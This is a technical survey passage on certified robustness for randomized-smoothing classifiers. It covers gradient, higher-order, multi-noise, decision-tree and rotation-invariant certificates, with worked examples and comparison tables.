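When only p is known, the worst-case classifier returns class 1 wherever the density ratio r(z) is below a constant. Adding the gradient constraint replaces that constant with a linear function of position. For an attack directly against the gradient, only the position along the attack matters. The ratio is an exponential function of that position, so a straight line crosses it at most twice. Class 1 is therefore the slab between two parallel hyperplanes, and class 0 is everything outside it.

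Let the front wall, on the side the attack moves towards, be aσ from x, and the back wall bσ from x. Write G for the length of the gradient. The walls and the certified radius R = rσ then follow from three equations:

Φ(a) − Φ(−b) = p

φ(a) − φ(b) = σG

Φ(a − r) − Φ(−b − r) = 1/2.

The first two determine the slab, and the third gives the attack at which the vote is tied. If G is as large as possible, the slab's back boundary moves to infinity and the radius is the usual σΦ⁻¹(p).

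When p = 0.8, σ = 1 and G = 0.14, the front wall is at a = 1.02 and the back wall is at b = 1.68. Of the noise, 15.4% lands in class 0 beyond the front wall and 4.6% lands in class 0 beyond the back wall. The certified radius is 1.01, compared with 0.84 from p alone. If the gradient were zero, both walls would be 1.28 away and the radius would be 1.27.

The case of zero gradient gives the largest ℓ2 radius this method can ever certify for a given p.

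| Vote share p | Radius from p alone | Radius with zero gradient | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.03σ | 0.22σ | 8.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.25σ | 0.68σ | 2.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84σ | 1.27σ | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28σ | 1.64σ | 1.3 |
| 0.99 | 2.33σ | 2.58σ | 1.1 |

A zero gradient forces the worst-case classifier to put half of its class 0 probability on the side of x away from the attack, where it helps the attack very little. The effect is roughly that of halving 1 − p, which moves the class 0 boundary on the attack's side much farther from x at p = 0.6 but only slightly farther at p = 0.99.

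### Why the ℓ2 gain is small

Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing*, independently derived the same ℓ2 certificate. They call it second-order because it rests on a limit to how quickly the slope of a smoothed vote share can change. (Their gradient equation has the sign used above. The one printed by Mohapatra and colleagues has the opposite sign, which does not reduce to the half-space case.)

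They prove that the certificate is tight, so no method can prove a larger ℓ2 radius from p and the length of the gradient, and present this as a negative result. The gradient can be zero even when class 0 is not spread evenly around x, because two regions on opposite sides of x, which they call a "sandwich", are enough to cancel it.

Adding the gradient can still leave much of the robustness unproved. For the ball-shaped decision region, the gradient at x is zero by symmetry. With p = 0.84, the certified radius rises from 1σ to 1.40σ, but the true radius on CIFAR-10 is 8.9σ. In the stripe example, nearly all of class 0 lies on one side, and the gradient is 86% of its maximum. The certified radius rises only from 1.10 to 1.13, although no attack succeeds at any distance.

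### A certified region that is not a ball

The gradient has a direction, so the certificate depends on the angle between the attack and the gradient. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the certified region is convex and symmetric around the line of the gradient. The certified radius in every direction is at least as large as the radius directly against the gradient.

For a linear base classifier, the certified region becomes the entire half-space on x's side of the boundary, because only one classifier has the maximum gradient in that direction and the two measurements identify it. The region includes all the harmless attacks that the ordinary certificate's ball leaves out.

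A large gradient helps against sideways attacks but does not increase the ℓ2 radius. With p = 0.8 and σ = 1, a gradient at its maximum certifies a half-space whose edge is 0.84 from x, while a zero gradient certifies a ball of radius 1.27 around x.

The gradient's direction also matters for attacks measured in other norms. Because the certified region is convex, certifying an ℓ1 radius only requires checking attacks that change a single coordinate. In an image, the gradient is usually spread over many pixels, so changing any one pixel moves the input almost perpendicular to it. Attacks on only the red channel are similarly restricted. If the gradient is equally strong in all three colour channels, even the worst red-only attack is 55° away from the direction opposite the gradient.

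Mohapatra and colleagues tested the certificate on the networks of Cohen and colleagues, with 200,000 noisy copies per image on CIFAR-10 and 1.25 million on ImageNet.

| Attack | Change in certified accuracy |
|---|---|
| general ℓ2 | marginal gain on both datasets |
| ℓ2, red channel only | significant gain on both |
| ℓ1 | significant gain on both, but uniform smoothing noise still does better |
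| ℓ∞ | small gain on CIFAR-10, with 4 million copies |

They attribute the marginal ℓ2 gain to existing ℓ2 radii already being near-optimal. The tightness result suggests another explanation, that the gradient provides little information about ℓ2 robustness. A network with ball-like decision regions would also show a marginal gain, however much the existing radii underestimated its robustness. So the experiment is weak evidence about how much ℓ2 robustness goes unproved.

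### The cost of measuring a gradient

Estimating every coordinate of the gradient takes a number of copies proportional to d, which Mohapatra and colleagues put at 10 billion for CIFAR-10 and nearly a trillion for ImageNet. The ℓ2 certificate needs only an upper bound on the gradient's length, which takes far fewer copies. The method splits the copies into two groups, averages the noise vectors of the class 1 copies in each, and takes the dot product of the two averages. This estimates σ⁴G², because the two groups' sampling errors are independent and their contribution to the dot product averages to zero.

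The confidence bound of Levine and colleagues still requires a number of copies proportional to d. They tried it on MNIST digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels and saw significant gains only with 10 million copies or more. With 100,000 copies and a true gradient of zero, the upper bound on σG is about 0.59 even for these 49 pixels, which is too loose to help because no smoothed classifier can have σG above 0.40.

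The estimator of Mohapatra and colleagues needs a number of copies proportional to √d. With their sample sizes, it gives an upper bound on σG of about 0.04 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the true gradient is zero. This bound is useful at p = 0.8, where σG can be as large as 0.28. Above p of about 0.98, σG is always below 0.04, so the bound adds no information. This fits their finding that most of the improvement came at small radii and that even 6.4 million copies would not produce gains at very large radii.

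For ℓ∞ attacks, the certificate needs the sum of the absolute gradient coordinates, and the computation needed to estimate that sum still grows in proportion to d. All tests except the one with 4 million copies therefore used the old rule of dividing the ℓ2 radius by √d.

Levine and colleagues also propose a cheaper measurement, dipole smoothing, which has no explicit dependence on d. It classifies copies in opposite pairs, x + η and x − η. Let S be the share of pairs in which both copies are class 1, and let N = p − S. The certificate after an attack of size ε is

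Φ(Φ⁻¹(N) − ε/σ) + Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 + S)/2) − ε/σ) − Φ(Φ⁻¹((1 − S)/2) − ε/σ).

Two class 0 votes on opposite sides of x cannot both help the same attack. For a half-space with p above one half, no pair has two class 0 votes, the first and third terms cancel, and the ordinary certificate remains. For the ball, both copies in a pair always get the same class, so N is zero and the radius is again 1.40σ. If opposite copies voted independently with p = 0.8, the radius would be 0.90σ instead of 0.84σ.

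With 100,000 copies, dipole smoothing helped on CIFAR-10 at every noise level from σ = 0.25 up. On ImageNet the gains were modest, and clearer with a million copies. Images with small radii benefited most. When the classifier gave every copy the same label, the radius fell slightly, for example from 1.91 to 1.89 at σ = 0.5, because pairing leaves fewer independent samples.

Li and colleagues compared their double sampling method with the published curves for the gradient method of Mohapatra and colleagues. Double sampling visibly improved on the single-noise certificate with 100,000 noisy copies of the input. The gradient method used two to twelve times as many copies, but its improvement was small, especially on ImageNet. The two methods used different networks and different smoothing noise, so the comparison does not show which is better for a given smoothed classifier. With ordinary Gaussian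 noise, the gradient method may do better, since Gupta and colleagues found double sampling slightly worse than the single-noise certificate there.

*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* extends the approach to models that predict a number, using the mean, variance and gradient length.

### All the derivatives at one point

The gradient gives only the first-order term of a Taylor series. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that the full Taylor series of a Gaussian-smoothed classifier around any point converges to the smoothed classifier everywhere. Each derivative of a Gaussian density is a polynomial times the density, so each derivative of the vote share is an average of a polynomial in the noise over the class 1 copies. They show that, at any fixed distance from x, the terms eventually shrink fast enough for the sum to converge.

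This result is the basis for the earlier claim that a certificate using every derivative at x would be exact. So with two classes, hard labels under one noise distribution at one input are enough, in principle, to reduce the underestimation ν to zero.

For the ball, exact values of p and the sum of p's second derivatives along all the coordinates would raise the certified radius from 1σ to the true 8.9σ. This sum depends on the average squared length of the noise among class 1 copies. For a given p, it is lowest when class 1 takes the shortest noise vectors, which makes class 1 a ball, just as the gradient is largest when class 1 is a half-space.

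Sampling error removes most of that gain. With 100,000 copies, under the normal approximation used earlier for the ball, the sum is uncertain enough that class 0 could occupy the 0.7% of the noise farthest in the attack direction. The certified radius is then at most about 2.2σ.

Other decision regions would need more derivatives, and the number of derivatives grows quickly with their order. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 first derivatives and 4.7 million distinct second derivatives, and an ImageNet photograph has 11 billion second derivatives. Li and colleagues call the full problem intractable because it has infinitely many constraints. They contrast it with double sampling, where one extra number can be enough, but only with the right probing noise, which nobody knows how to choose in advance.

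Unlimited computing power for the optimisation would not solve the sampling problem. Adding up the whole Taylor series for one attack δ is equivalent to weighting each vote at x by the density ratio r(z), so that copies drawn around x can stand in for copies drawn around x + δ. The average squared weight is exp(ε²/σ²), which is about 8,000 for an attack of 3σ and 70 billion for one of 5σ, and a few very rare copies account for most of the total. After an attack of 5σ, half of the noise lies in a region where only one in 3.5 million of the original copies falls. For the ball's true radius of 8.9σ, fewer than one in 10¹⁸ do. Derivatives estimated from any feasible number of copies therefore lack the information about that region that the exact derivatives at x contain.

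### Using the model's scores

Many networks also give each class a score, which is a different kind of extra information. *A Framework for Robustness Certification of Smoothed Classifiers Using F-Divergences* (Dvijotham, Hayes and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes an "information-limited" setting, which uses only class probabilities, from a "full-information" setting, which can use the distribution of the model's scores under the smoothing noise.

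Their method replaces the shifted noise with a larger set of distributions. An f-divergence measures how far one distribution is from another, based on their density ratio. An attack of size ε produces a known divergence, and the certificate covers every distribution within it. The method therefore works with many kinds of noise, but it also covers distributions that no attack can produce. Yang and colleagues note that, when only the class probability is known, the relaxation becomes tight if it uses all hockey-stick divergences at once, which is not feasible in practice.

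*Certifying Confidence via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) certifies the average score. For each threshold t, it applies the ordinary Gaussian bound to the share of copies that score above t, then adds up the results over all thresholds. If every copy scores 0.6, for example, the average is certified to stay at 0.6 under any attack, while a bound based only on the average would give a radius of 0.25σ. In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using the distribution of scores gave better guarantees than using the average alone.

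Li and colleagues doubt that this helps classification. They argue that if the base classifier is right on more than half of the noisy copies, rounding its scores to 0 or 1 can only increase the radius. Rounding does as well in the example just given, because every copy then votes for class 1, but the argument does not hold in general. Suppose class 1 scores 1 on 55% of the copies and 0.49 on the rest. Rounding gives p = 0.55 and a radius of 0.13σ, while the score distribution certifies that the average score stays above one half up to a radius of 2.19σ.

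That larger radius applies to a different smoothed classifier, which averages scores instead of counting votes. For a majority vote, knowing the distribution of scores doesn't change the single-noise certificate. The distribution gives the confidence of the votes but not where they occur, so a half-space classifier with the same p can have the same distribution.

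## Adding enough noises to recover the whole decision region

A certificate can use more than one probing noise, and each additional noise can rule out more candidates for the worst-case classifier. Ettedgui and colleagues prove that a finite number of noises can bring the certificate as close as desired to the optimal one. The number of noises in their proof grows exponentially with the dimension, but far fewer are enough if we already know something about the decision region.

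### The Neyman–Pearson lemma with several constraints

Let q₁, …, qₙ be the densities of n noises, including the smoothing noise around x, and let p₁, …, pₙ be the vote shares of class 1 under them. After an attack δ, the smoothing noise has density q₀(z − δ). For any non-negative constants k₁, …, kₙ, let S be the set of points where

q₀(z − δ) ≤ k₁q₁(z) + … + kₙqₙ(z).

We can compare h with the classifier that returns class 1 exactly on S. By the generalised lemma, if h's vote share is at least as high as this classifier's under each of the n noises, it is also at least as high after the attack.

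The proof is another swap argument. The attacked density is at most the weighted sum on the right where h returns class 0 inside S, and larger than that sum where h returns class 1 outside S. So h's lead after the attack is at least k₁ times its lead under q₁, plus k₂ times its lead under q₂, and so on, and none of these terms is negative.

To get a certificate, we choose constants that bring the vote shares of S close to the measured ones without exceeding them. The vote share of S after the attack is then a valid certificate for δ. If all n vote shares match exactly, it is the largest certificate that follows from these measurements. With one noise, the rule reduces to the usual threshold on the density ratio.

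Ettedgui and colleagues credit the lemma to Chernoff and Scheffe (1952), in *A Generalization of the Neyman-Pearson Fundamental Lemma*, but the rule is older. Dantzig and Wald (1951), in *On the Fundamental Lemma of Neyman and Pearson*, attribute the version with several constraints to Neyman and Pearson, who showed that a set of this form is optimal. Dantzig and Wald proved that an optimal set exists whenever any set meets the constraints, and that under a mild restriction every optimal set has this form. Chernoff and Scheffe extended the problem to objectives that combine several integrals.

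Ettedgui and colleagues allow only positive constants, which can waste information. The textbook version, which *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) reproduces for fair lending decisions, allows constants of either sign when the vote shares must match exactly. The four-cell example from the section on double sampling, with p = 0.7, shows the difference if the probing noise instead covers the two cells outside the ball and class 1 has only 10% of the vote there. Class 0 must then fill most of the outside cells, and class 1 keeps 65% of the vote after the attack, whereas the certificate stays at 46% with positive constants only. The constant for the probing noise is negative here because the certificate improves by using the fact that class 1's share is low.

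### More noises, fewer copies of each

When the vote shares are known exactly, adding a noise cannot lower the certificate. The certificate is a minimum over all classifiers that match the measurements, and an extra measurement cannot add classifiers to that set.

One extra noise can greatly increase the certified radius. With smoothing noise uniform on a ball of radius r, the constant classifier had a certified radius of 0.024r on CIFAR-10. If we add a probing noise uniform on a ball of radius 2r around x, and class 1's vote share under that noise is exactly 1, then class 1 fills the larger ball. The smoothing noise stays inside that ball after any attack of size up to r, so the certificate is 1 for all such attacks.

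With 50,000 copies of each noise, this probe is useless. Even if all of its copies agree, up to 0.015% of the larger ball could still be class 0, which is far more than the 2⁻³⁰⁷² of it that the whole smoothing ball takes up. A much smaller probing ball, with a radius of about 1.002r, works best and raises the certified radius to roughly 0.06r.

Extra noises also leave fewer copies for the smoothing noise. The next table shows the radius that the smoothing noise alone can still certify, under Gaussian smoothing, when several noises equally share 100,000 copies and a permitted error probability of 0.001.

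| Number of noises | 80% of copies agree | All copies agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83σ | 3.81σ |
| 2 | 0.82σ | 3.61σ |
| 10 | 0.79σ | 3.11σ |
| 100 | 0.65σ | 2.28σ |
| 1,000 | 0.17σ | 1.13σ |

The other noises have to make up for this loss before they bring any gain. With two noises, the loss is slight. In one MNIST comparison by Li and colleagues, double sampling lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.25 from 95.2% to 95.1%, but raised accuracy at larger radii. With a hundred noises, the loss would be substantial unless most of them were informative.

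### Tiling the space with cubes

Theorem 2 of Ettedgui and colleagues uses smoothing noise that is uniform on a cube centered at x with side length 2r. It shows that for any attack size ε and tolerance ξ, there is a finite set of noises whose certificate is within ξ of the optimal one.

The proof divides the space into small cubes and probes each with uniform noise. If a cube's vote share is exactly 1, the proof sets its constant k so that the weighted density equals that of the smoothing noise. For all other cubes, k is zero. The certificate is the fraction of the shifted smoothing noise that lands in cubes lying wholly in class 1. A cube cut by the decision boundary counts as class 0, even if most of it is class 1. As the cubes shrink, the cut cubes take up less and less volume, provided the boundary has no volume.

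To illustrate the argument in two dimensions, let x be the origin and let the smoothing noise be uniform on the square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate. Class 0 is the region where the coordinates add up to more than 3, and class 1 is everything else. The noise does not reach class 0, so class 1 has p = 1. An attack of (1, 1), with length 1.41, moves the noise to the square from 0 to 2. Class 0 covers a corner triangle of that square with area 0.5 out of 4, so class 1 keeps 0.875 of the vote, and no attack of this length lowers that share further. From p alone, one can guarantee class 1 only the overlap of the old and new squares, which is 0.25 of the vote.

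Sixteen probe squares of side 0.5 make up the shifted noise. Thirteen lie wholly in class 1, the boundary cuts two, and one lies wholly in class 0, so the certified share is 13/16, or about 0.81. Smaller squares would leave less area uncertified along the boundary.

| Side of each square | Squares needed | Certified share after this attack |
|---|---|---|
| no probing | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 36 | 0.75 |
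| 0.5 | 100 | 0.81 |
| 0.25 | 400 | 0.84 |
| 0.1 | 2,500 | 0.86 |
| optimal certificate | | 0.875 |

The middle column counts the squares needed to cover everywhere an attack of length 1.41 could move the noise. A certificate has to hold for all these attacks. On a coarse grid, an attack in a slightly different direction can lower the certified share a little more, but with squares of side 0.5 the difference is less than 0.01.

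With squares of side 0.5, there are ten per axis, or 100 in all. In d dimensions, ten per axis gives 10^d cubes, which is 10⁷⁸⁴ for MNIST, 10³⁰⁷² for CIFAR-10 and 10¹⁵⁰⁵²⁸ for ImageNet. Even two per axis would give about 10²³⁶ cubes for MNIST.

Dividing each axis into ten would also be far too coarse. On CIFAR-10, a cube of side 0.2r measures about 11r from corner to corner, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.58r in any direction. A flat boundary perpendicular to the cubes' long diagonals could cut almost every cube that the noise reaches, and the proof's rule would then certify almost nothing.

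### What a sampled version would need

The proof counts a cube only if its vote share is exactly 1, and no finite sample can establish that. Suppose each of the 100 squares gets 1,000 copies, with the permitted error divided equally among the squares. Even if all 1,000 copies in a square agree, the lower bound on its vote share is 0.989, so no square would ever count under the proof's rule.

A better rule gives each cube partial credit. Let p_j be the vote share in cube j, and let f_j be the fraction of the cube that lies inside the shifted noise. The worst-case classifier puts class 0 in that part first, so the part of the cube that is certainly both class 1 and inside the shifted noise is

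max(0, p_j + f_j − 1).

Adding this up over all cubes and dividing by the number of cubes that fit in the noise gives a valid certificate. A cube wholly inside the shifted noise counts at its measured vote share, even if the decision boundary cuts through it, so the certificate loses tightness only at cubes on the edge of the shifted noise. Replacing each p_j with its lower confidence bound keeps the certificate valid with the chosen confidence.

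In the two-dimensional example, this rule certifies about 0.86 after the attack of (1, 1), using 100,000 copies in total. That is more than the proof's rule certifies with the same squares and exact vote shares.

Even with the improved rule, the method still fails in high dimensions, because almost every cube touches the edge of the shifted noise in some coordinate. The number of samples needed also rises. With 10³⁰⁷² cubes and the permitted error divided among them, raising one cube's lower bound to 0.99 would take about 700,000 agreeing copies.

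### How many noises are enough

The tiling is only one way to prove the theorem, so the exponential number of noises it uses may not be necessary. Two other results need far fewer noises, but they assume much more.

| Result | Assumed knowledge | Probing noises |
|---|---|---|
| Ettedgui and colleagues, Theorem 2 | none | exponentially many |
| Ettedgui and colleagues, Proposition 2 | the boundary is a cone | two |
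| Li and colleagues, Theorem 1 | the decision region itself | one |

Proposition 2 requires the worst-case classifier to have a cone-shaped boundary as well as matching vote shares, so only the cone's half-angle θ is unknown. A wider cone takes up more of any ball around x, so the vote shares under two uniform noises on concentric balls determine θ. The optimal certificate can then be calculated directly.

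If the tip of the cone is at x, one noise is enough. The cone fills the same fraction of every ball centered at x, so measuring at a second radius adds no information. Under uniform smoothing noise, p is that fraction, and anyone who knew that the region was a cone could compute the optimal certificate from p alone. A second measurement becomes useful when the tip lies at an unknown distance along the axis. Ettedgui and colleagues propose finding that distance from the radius at which the vote share first drops below 1.

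Sampling limits this method as well. For a 45° cone on CIFAR-10, all 100,000 copies would agree, which shows only that θ is below about 86° and certifies a radius of about 0.07r. This is roughly three times the single-noise radius, but the true radius is 1.0r. A wedge is easier because its share of the ball is proportional to its angle in any dimension, so 100,000 copies are enough to determine a 45° half-angle to within a degree.

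Ettedgui and colleagues suggest that a limited number of concentric noises might also be enough to map piecewise linear boundaries, which include those of all ReLU networks. This seems doubtful without further knowledge of the boundary, because noises that are symmetric around x show how much of class 0 lies at each distance from x, but not in which direction.

Suppose the input is a single number, with x = 0 and σ = 1, and h returns class 0 only between 1 and 2 and between −3 and −2. No attack changes the smoothed prediction, because class 0 never gets more than about 38% of the vote. But under any symmetric noise, class 0 gets the same vote share as it would from a classifier that returns class 0 only between 1 and 3, whose true radius is 1.067. A certificate based on symmetric noises can therefore never exceed 1.067, however many noises it uses, while p alone gives 1.006. A noise that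 covered only one side of x would distinguish the two classifiers.

### Why one noise can be enough

Theorem 1 of Li and colleagues applies to any decision region, as long as there are two classes and the smoothing noise reaches the whole input space. The probing noise must cover exactly the region where h returns one of the classes, say class 1. As with the ball in the section on double sampling, a vote share of 1 under this noise, together with the measured p, leaves only one possible classifier, apart from differences of zero volume, so one can calculate its vote share after any attack. With C classes, the same argument needs C − 1 probing noises, one for each class but the last, or 999 for ImageNet.

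This result proves only that a suitable noise exists for every classifier. Constructing the noise requires knowing which class h returns at every input, and someone who knew that could calculate the optimal certificate without any probe. Li and colleagues acknowledge that finding such a noise for a neural network is hard.

This weakens their argument, mentioned in the previous section, that one probing noise can replace infinitely many derivatives. The list of derivatives is the same for every classifier, so it can be written down in advance, but the right noise depends on the decision region one wants to recover.

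The theorem is more useful for checking a guess at the decision region, perhaps one taken from a simpler model of the network, because the two vote shares measure how far the guess is from the true region. The guess has to be very good, though. Under Gaussian noise, if it is wrong on 0.1% of the smoothing noise, an attack of size 3σ could raise that share to 46%.

The number of noises is also a poor measure of how many samples are needed. Suppose h is known to return a single class throughout each of the 100 squares in the earlier example. If each square had half the probability of the one before, a single probing noise could in principle identify all 100 classes, because every combination of classes would produce a different vote share. But fewer than one noisy copy in 10³⁰ would land in the last square, so no feasible sample could reveal its class.

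### Computing the certificate

Once all the vote shares are known, one still has to find the worst-case classifier. This step does not use the neural network again. Ettedgui and colleagues describe fitting the constants k₁, …, kₙ as a hard stochastic optimisation problem and leave it open.

Uniform noises make it easier. Their densities are constant wherever they are positive, so within the shifted noise, whether a point belongs to S depends only on which probing noises cover it. Ettedgui and colleagues state without proof that n uniform noises allow at most 2ⁿ different sets S. This holds for concentric balls and for noises that do not overlap, but two partly overlapping noises allow five sets, one more than 2². For 100 separate squares, 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰, too many sets to try one by one. No search is needed, though, because the partial-credit formula can be applied to each square separately.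 The formula also works for concentric balls, since subtracting the measurements for neighbouring balls gives the vote share in each ring.

Gaussian probes avoid the numerical problem of densities and volumes becoming extremely large or small in high dimensions. For example, a ball of radius 1 in 784 dimensions has a volume of about e⁻¹⁵⁰⁴. If the smoothing noise is spherically symmetric and the probes are Gaussian, S depends on only two numbers, the position along the attack and the distance from the attack's axis. Under a Gaussian probe, the position has a normal distribution and the distance has a scaled chi distribution with d − 1 degrees of freedom. (The theorem gives d − 2, but its proof gives d − 1.) One can therefore test any choice of constants by sampling in two dimensions, whatever the size of the image. This doesn't reduce the number of noisy copies that the network has to classify.

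Fitting the constants is probably less forbidding than Ettedgui and colleagues suggest. For any constants of either sign, the vote share after the attack is at least

k₁p₁ + … + kₙpₙ − ∫ max(0, k₁q₁(z) + … + kₙqₙ(z) − q₀(z − δ)) dz.

Poorly chosen constants therefore weaken the certificate without invalidating it, as long as the integral is accurate. The expression is also concave in the constants, so a search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the global one. *Neyman-Pearson multiclass classification under label noise via empirical likelihood* (2026) describes the same strategy for classifiers with limits on several error rates, using standard convex optimisation to find the multipliers. The remaining difficulties are evaluating the integral accurately for many noises and choosing noises that improve the certificate enough to justify the copies they use.

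Li and colleagues write out the problem for any number of measurements, including gradients, and expect their double sampling algorithm to extend to it. However, they ran no experiments with more than one probing noise. Non-exhaustive literature searches in December 2026 found no implementation of the many-noise certificate.

*Position* (2025), a critique of how much certificates contribute to security, still presents the ordinary single-noise Gaussian formula as the best-performing way to certify smoothed classifiers. Sampling is already slow, so a certificate that needs more noisy copies of each input would have to give a much larger radius to be worth the extra time.

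## Decision trees and symmetric models: using the known form of the classifier

Knowing how h works can rule out candidates for the worst-case classifier without more noisy copies. In the previous section, for example, knowing that the decision region was a cone helped. Trained models rarely have cone-shaped regions, but some are decision trees, and others give the same answer however one rotates the input.

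### Discrete noise and a known rounding step

Lee and colleagues consider inputs whose features take a few fixed values, and attacks that change at most k features. When the features are binary, their noise keeps each one with probability α and flips it otherwise.

Suppose α = 0.8, p = 0.9 and k = 1. The noisy copies that flip the attacked feature make up 20% of the noise before the attack and 80% after it. The worst-case classifier puts all of class 0's 10% among these copies, and the attack quadruples it to 40%, so the single-noise certificate is 0.6.

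Adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.594 and rounding each feature to 0 or 1 produces exactly the same noise. Someone who didn't know about the rounding would have to use the Gaussian certificate, which for p = 0.9 would be only 0.34. That is too small to cover a change to even one binary feature, which has ℓ2 length 1.

Lee and colleagues compared the two certificates on one smoothed network, using MNIST digits with black-and-white pixels. They also searched every possible attack on one or two pixels. The table gives certified accuracy.

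| Method | One pixel changed | Two pixels changed |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian certificate, rounding ignored | 83.0% | 55.7% |
| Discrete certificate | 92.1% | 77.4% |
| Search over every attack | 95.4% | 92.6% |

For two-pixel attacks, taking the rounding into account recovers more than half of the shortfall. The full search checks about 307,000 attacks per image for two pixels and would have to check about 80 million for three.

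### An exact certificate for a smoothed tree

A decision tree tests one feature at each node and follows the branch for that feature's value until it reaches a leaf, which gives the class. Lee and colleagues find the worst attack on a smoothed tree exactly, without trying every attack. Their method requires binary features, two classes, and a tree that tests each feature at most once.

Under these conditions, we can compute the vote share from the leaves up. At each node, the share of class 1 is the average of the shares in its two branches, weighted by the probability that the noise sends the input down each branch. Changing a feature swaps the two weights at the single node that tests it.

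For every node, the algorithm computes the lowest share of class 1 that an attacker can reach with each number of changes from 0 to k at or below that node. The attacker can leave the node's own feature alone and divide all the changes between the two branches, or change it and divide the rest. The algorithm tries every division and keeps the lowest result. The work grows with the number of nodes times k². Trying every attack on 5 out of 1,024 features would require checking about 9 trillion combinations of features.

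The value at the root is the actual tree's vote share under the worst permitted attack, so it is the optimal certificate by definition. It also loses nothing to sampling, because the algorithm computes every probability exactly.

For example, let α = 0.75 and x = (1, 1, 1). The tree returns class 0 only if feature 1 is 1 and features 2 and 3 are both 0. It tests the features in order and stops as soon as the class is certain.

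| Changes allowed | Class 1 at feature 3's node | Class 1 at feature 2's node | Root: optimal certificate | Single-noise certificate | ν |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.750 | 0.938 | 0.953 | 0.953 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.813 | 0.859 | 0.859 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.438 | 0.578 | 0.484 | 0.094 |

In the second-to-last column, the calculation for three changes groups noisy copies by how many features the noise leaves unchanged. Copies with two or three unchanged features make up 0.844 of the noise before the attack and 0.156 after it. The worst-case classifier assigns all of these to class 1. To reach p = 0.953, it also assigns class 1 a further 0.109 from copies with one unchanged feature. The attack triples the probability of those copies, so class 1 ends with 0.156 + 0.328 = 0.484.

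Class 1 wins the smoothed vote at all eight possible inputs, but the single-noise certificate fails to certify robustness to three changes. There is no gap for one or two changes, because all the class 0 votes come from copies in which the noise flipped features 2 and 3, and those are the copies where an attack on these features helps class 0 most. Changing feature 1 as well would help class 1.

In this small example, closing the gap does not require knowing the whole tree. It is enough to know that h is deterministic and uses only these three features, because only three such classifiers have p = 0.953, and they all have the same optimal certificate. With many more features, this knowledge would rarely help, because a deterministic classifier can use the noise on the extra features as a source of randomness.

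The condition that each feature appears only once is essential. Suppose a tree tests feature 1 first and then tests feature 2 in both branches, returning class 1 whenever feature 2 is 1. At x = (1, 1), changing feature 2 lowers the vote share from 0.75 to 0.25. The algorithm would treat the two tests as separate features and return a minimum of 0.375, which is too high to be a valid certificate. If a feature appeared twice on the same path, even the calculation of p would be wrong, since both tests would use the same noisy value. The condition rules out some very simple classifiers, including a majority vote of three features.

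Lee and colleagues tested the method on Bace, a set of 1,513 molecules with 1,024 binary features that record which chemical substructures are present. The task is to predict a binary biophysical property. On the training molecules, the optimal certificate exceeded the single-noise one by an average of 0.358 for one changed feature and 0.402 for two. With their setting of α = 0.8, the difference can't exceed 0.6 in either case, so these averages are about 60% and 67% of the maximum. They did not report how often the optimal certificate was above one half when the single-noise one was below it.

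Knowing the model's form does not always reduce missing information. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, average many trees that each test a single feature. The noise on different features is independent, so they can combine the features' contributions one at a time and compute p exactly. Certifying about 2,000 MNIST images took 1.2 seconds. For numerical features, however, they put p into the ordinary radius formula, so the exact computation removes the sampling loss but leaves ν unchanged.

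Some work also restricts unsmoothed trees to make exact verification faster. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, verify a single tree in linear time, but the earlier exact method for ensembles takes exponential time. *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023) makes exact verification possible in polynomial time by training ensembles whose trees have thresholds that are far apart. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles*, extend this to boosted trees, for which verification takes polynomial time against ℓ∞ attacks but remains NP-hard for other norms.

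### Classifiers unchanged by rotation or translation

*Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) studies classifiers of point clouds, which are sets of points in two or three dimensions, such as those a laser scanner produces. The attacker can move every point, and the size of the attack is the ℓ2 norm of all the movements together. Some of these classifiers return the same class no matter how the whole cloud is rotated or shifted. Schuchardt and Günnemann prove that Gaussian smoothing preserves this property.

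The simplest way to use the symmetry is to compute the ordinary certificate first and then enlarge the certified region. If a rotation brings an attacked point cloud back within the certified radius of the original, the attack can't change the prediction. This adds many large attacks to the certified region, but it doesn't increase the certified radius, because some attacks, such as stretching the cloud, contain no rotation to undo.

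Schuchardt and Günnemann also use the symmetry when searching for the worst-case classifier. Each candidate must match p and return the same class for every rotation of a noisy cloud. The search therefore ranks whole sets of rotations by the ratio of the two densities after each is averaged over all rotations. The usual half-space is no longer a candidate, since rotating a cloud can move it across the boundary.

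If a classifier of a single point in the plane is unchanged by rotation, it can depend only on the point's distance from the origin. For a point at the origin with p = 0.8, the worst-case classifier therefore returns class 1 inside a disc of radius 1.79σ. The attacker has to move the point 1.46σ to tie the vote, compared with 0.84σ for a half-plane. Schuchardt and Günnemann report the same gain for a point cloud of norm 0.01 with σ = 0.5, where the largest certified stretching attack at p = 0.8 rises from 0.4 to 0.73.

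The gain almost disappears when the cloud is large compared with the noise. If the point starts 10σ from the origin, the radius grows by well under 1%. The noise then covers only a short, nearly straight arc of each circle around the origin, so the edge of the disc is almost flat there.

For translations, the restricted search does no better than enlarging the region afterwards. Subtracting the average movement from an attack leaves the part that a shift cannot undo. A half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to this part is already unchanged by shifts, so it remains the worst case.

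In the experiments, the clouds were much larger than the noise. Their average norm was 10.67 for MNIST digits converted to points and 19.17 for ModelNet40, a set of computer-designed objects, while σ was typically 0.1 or 0.15. Schuchardt and Günnemann added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each cloud and then rotated it. With σ = 0.1, a 2° rotation brought the ordinary certificate's success rate close to zero, because it moves a typical MNIST cloud by 0.37 and even unanimous votes from the 10,000 sampled copies would certify only a distance of 0.32. Both symmetry methods kept almost the same success rate at every angle up to 10°, and no sample was certifiable only by the restricted search.

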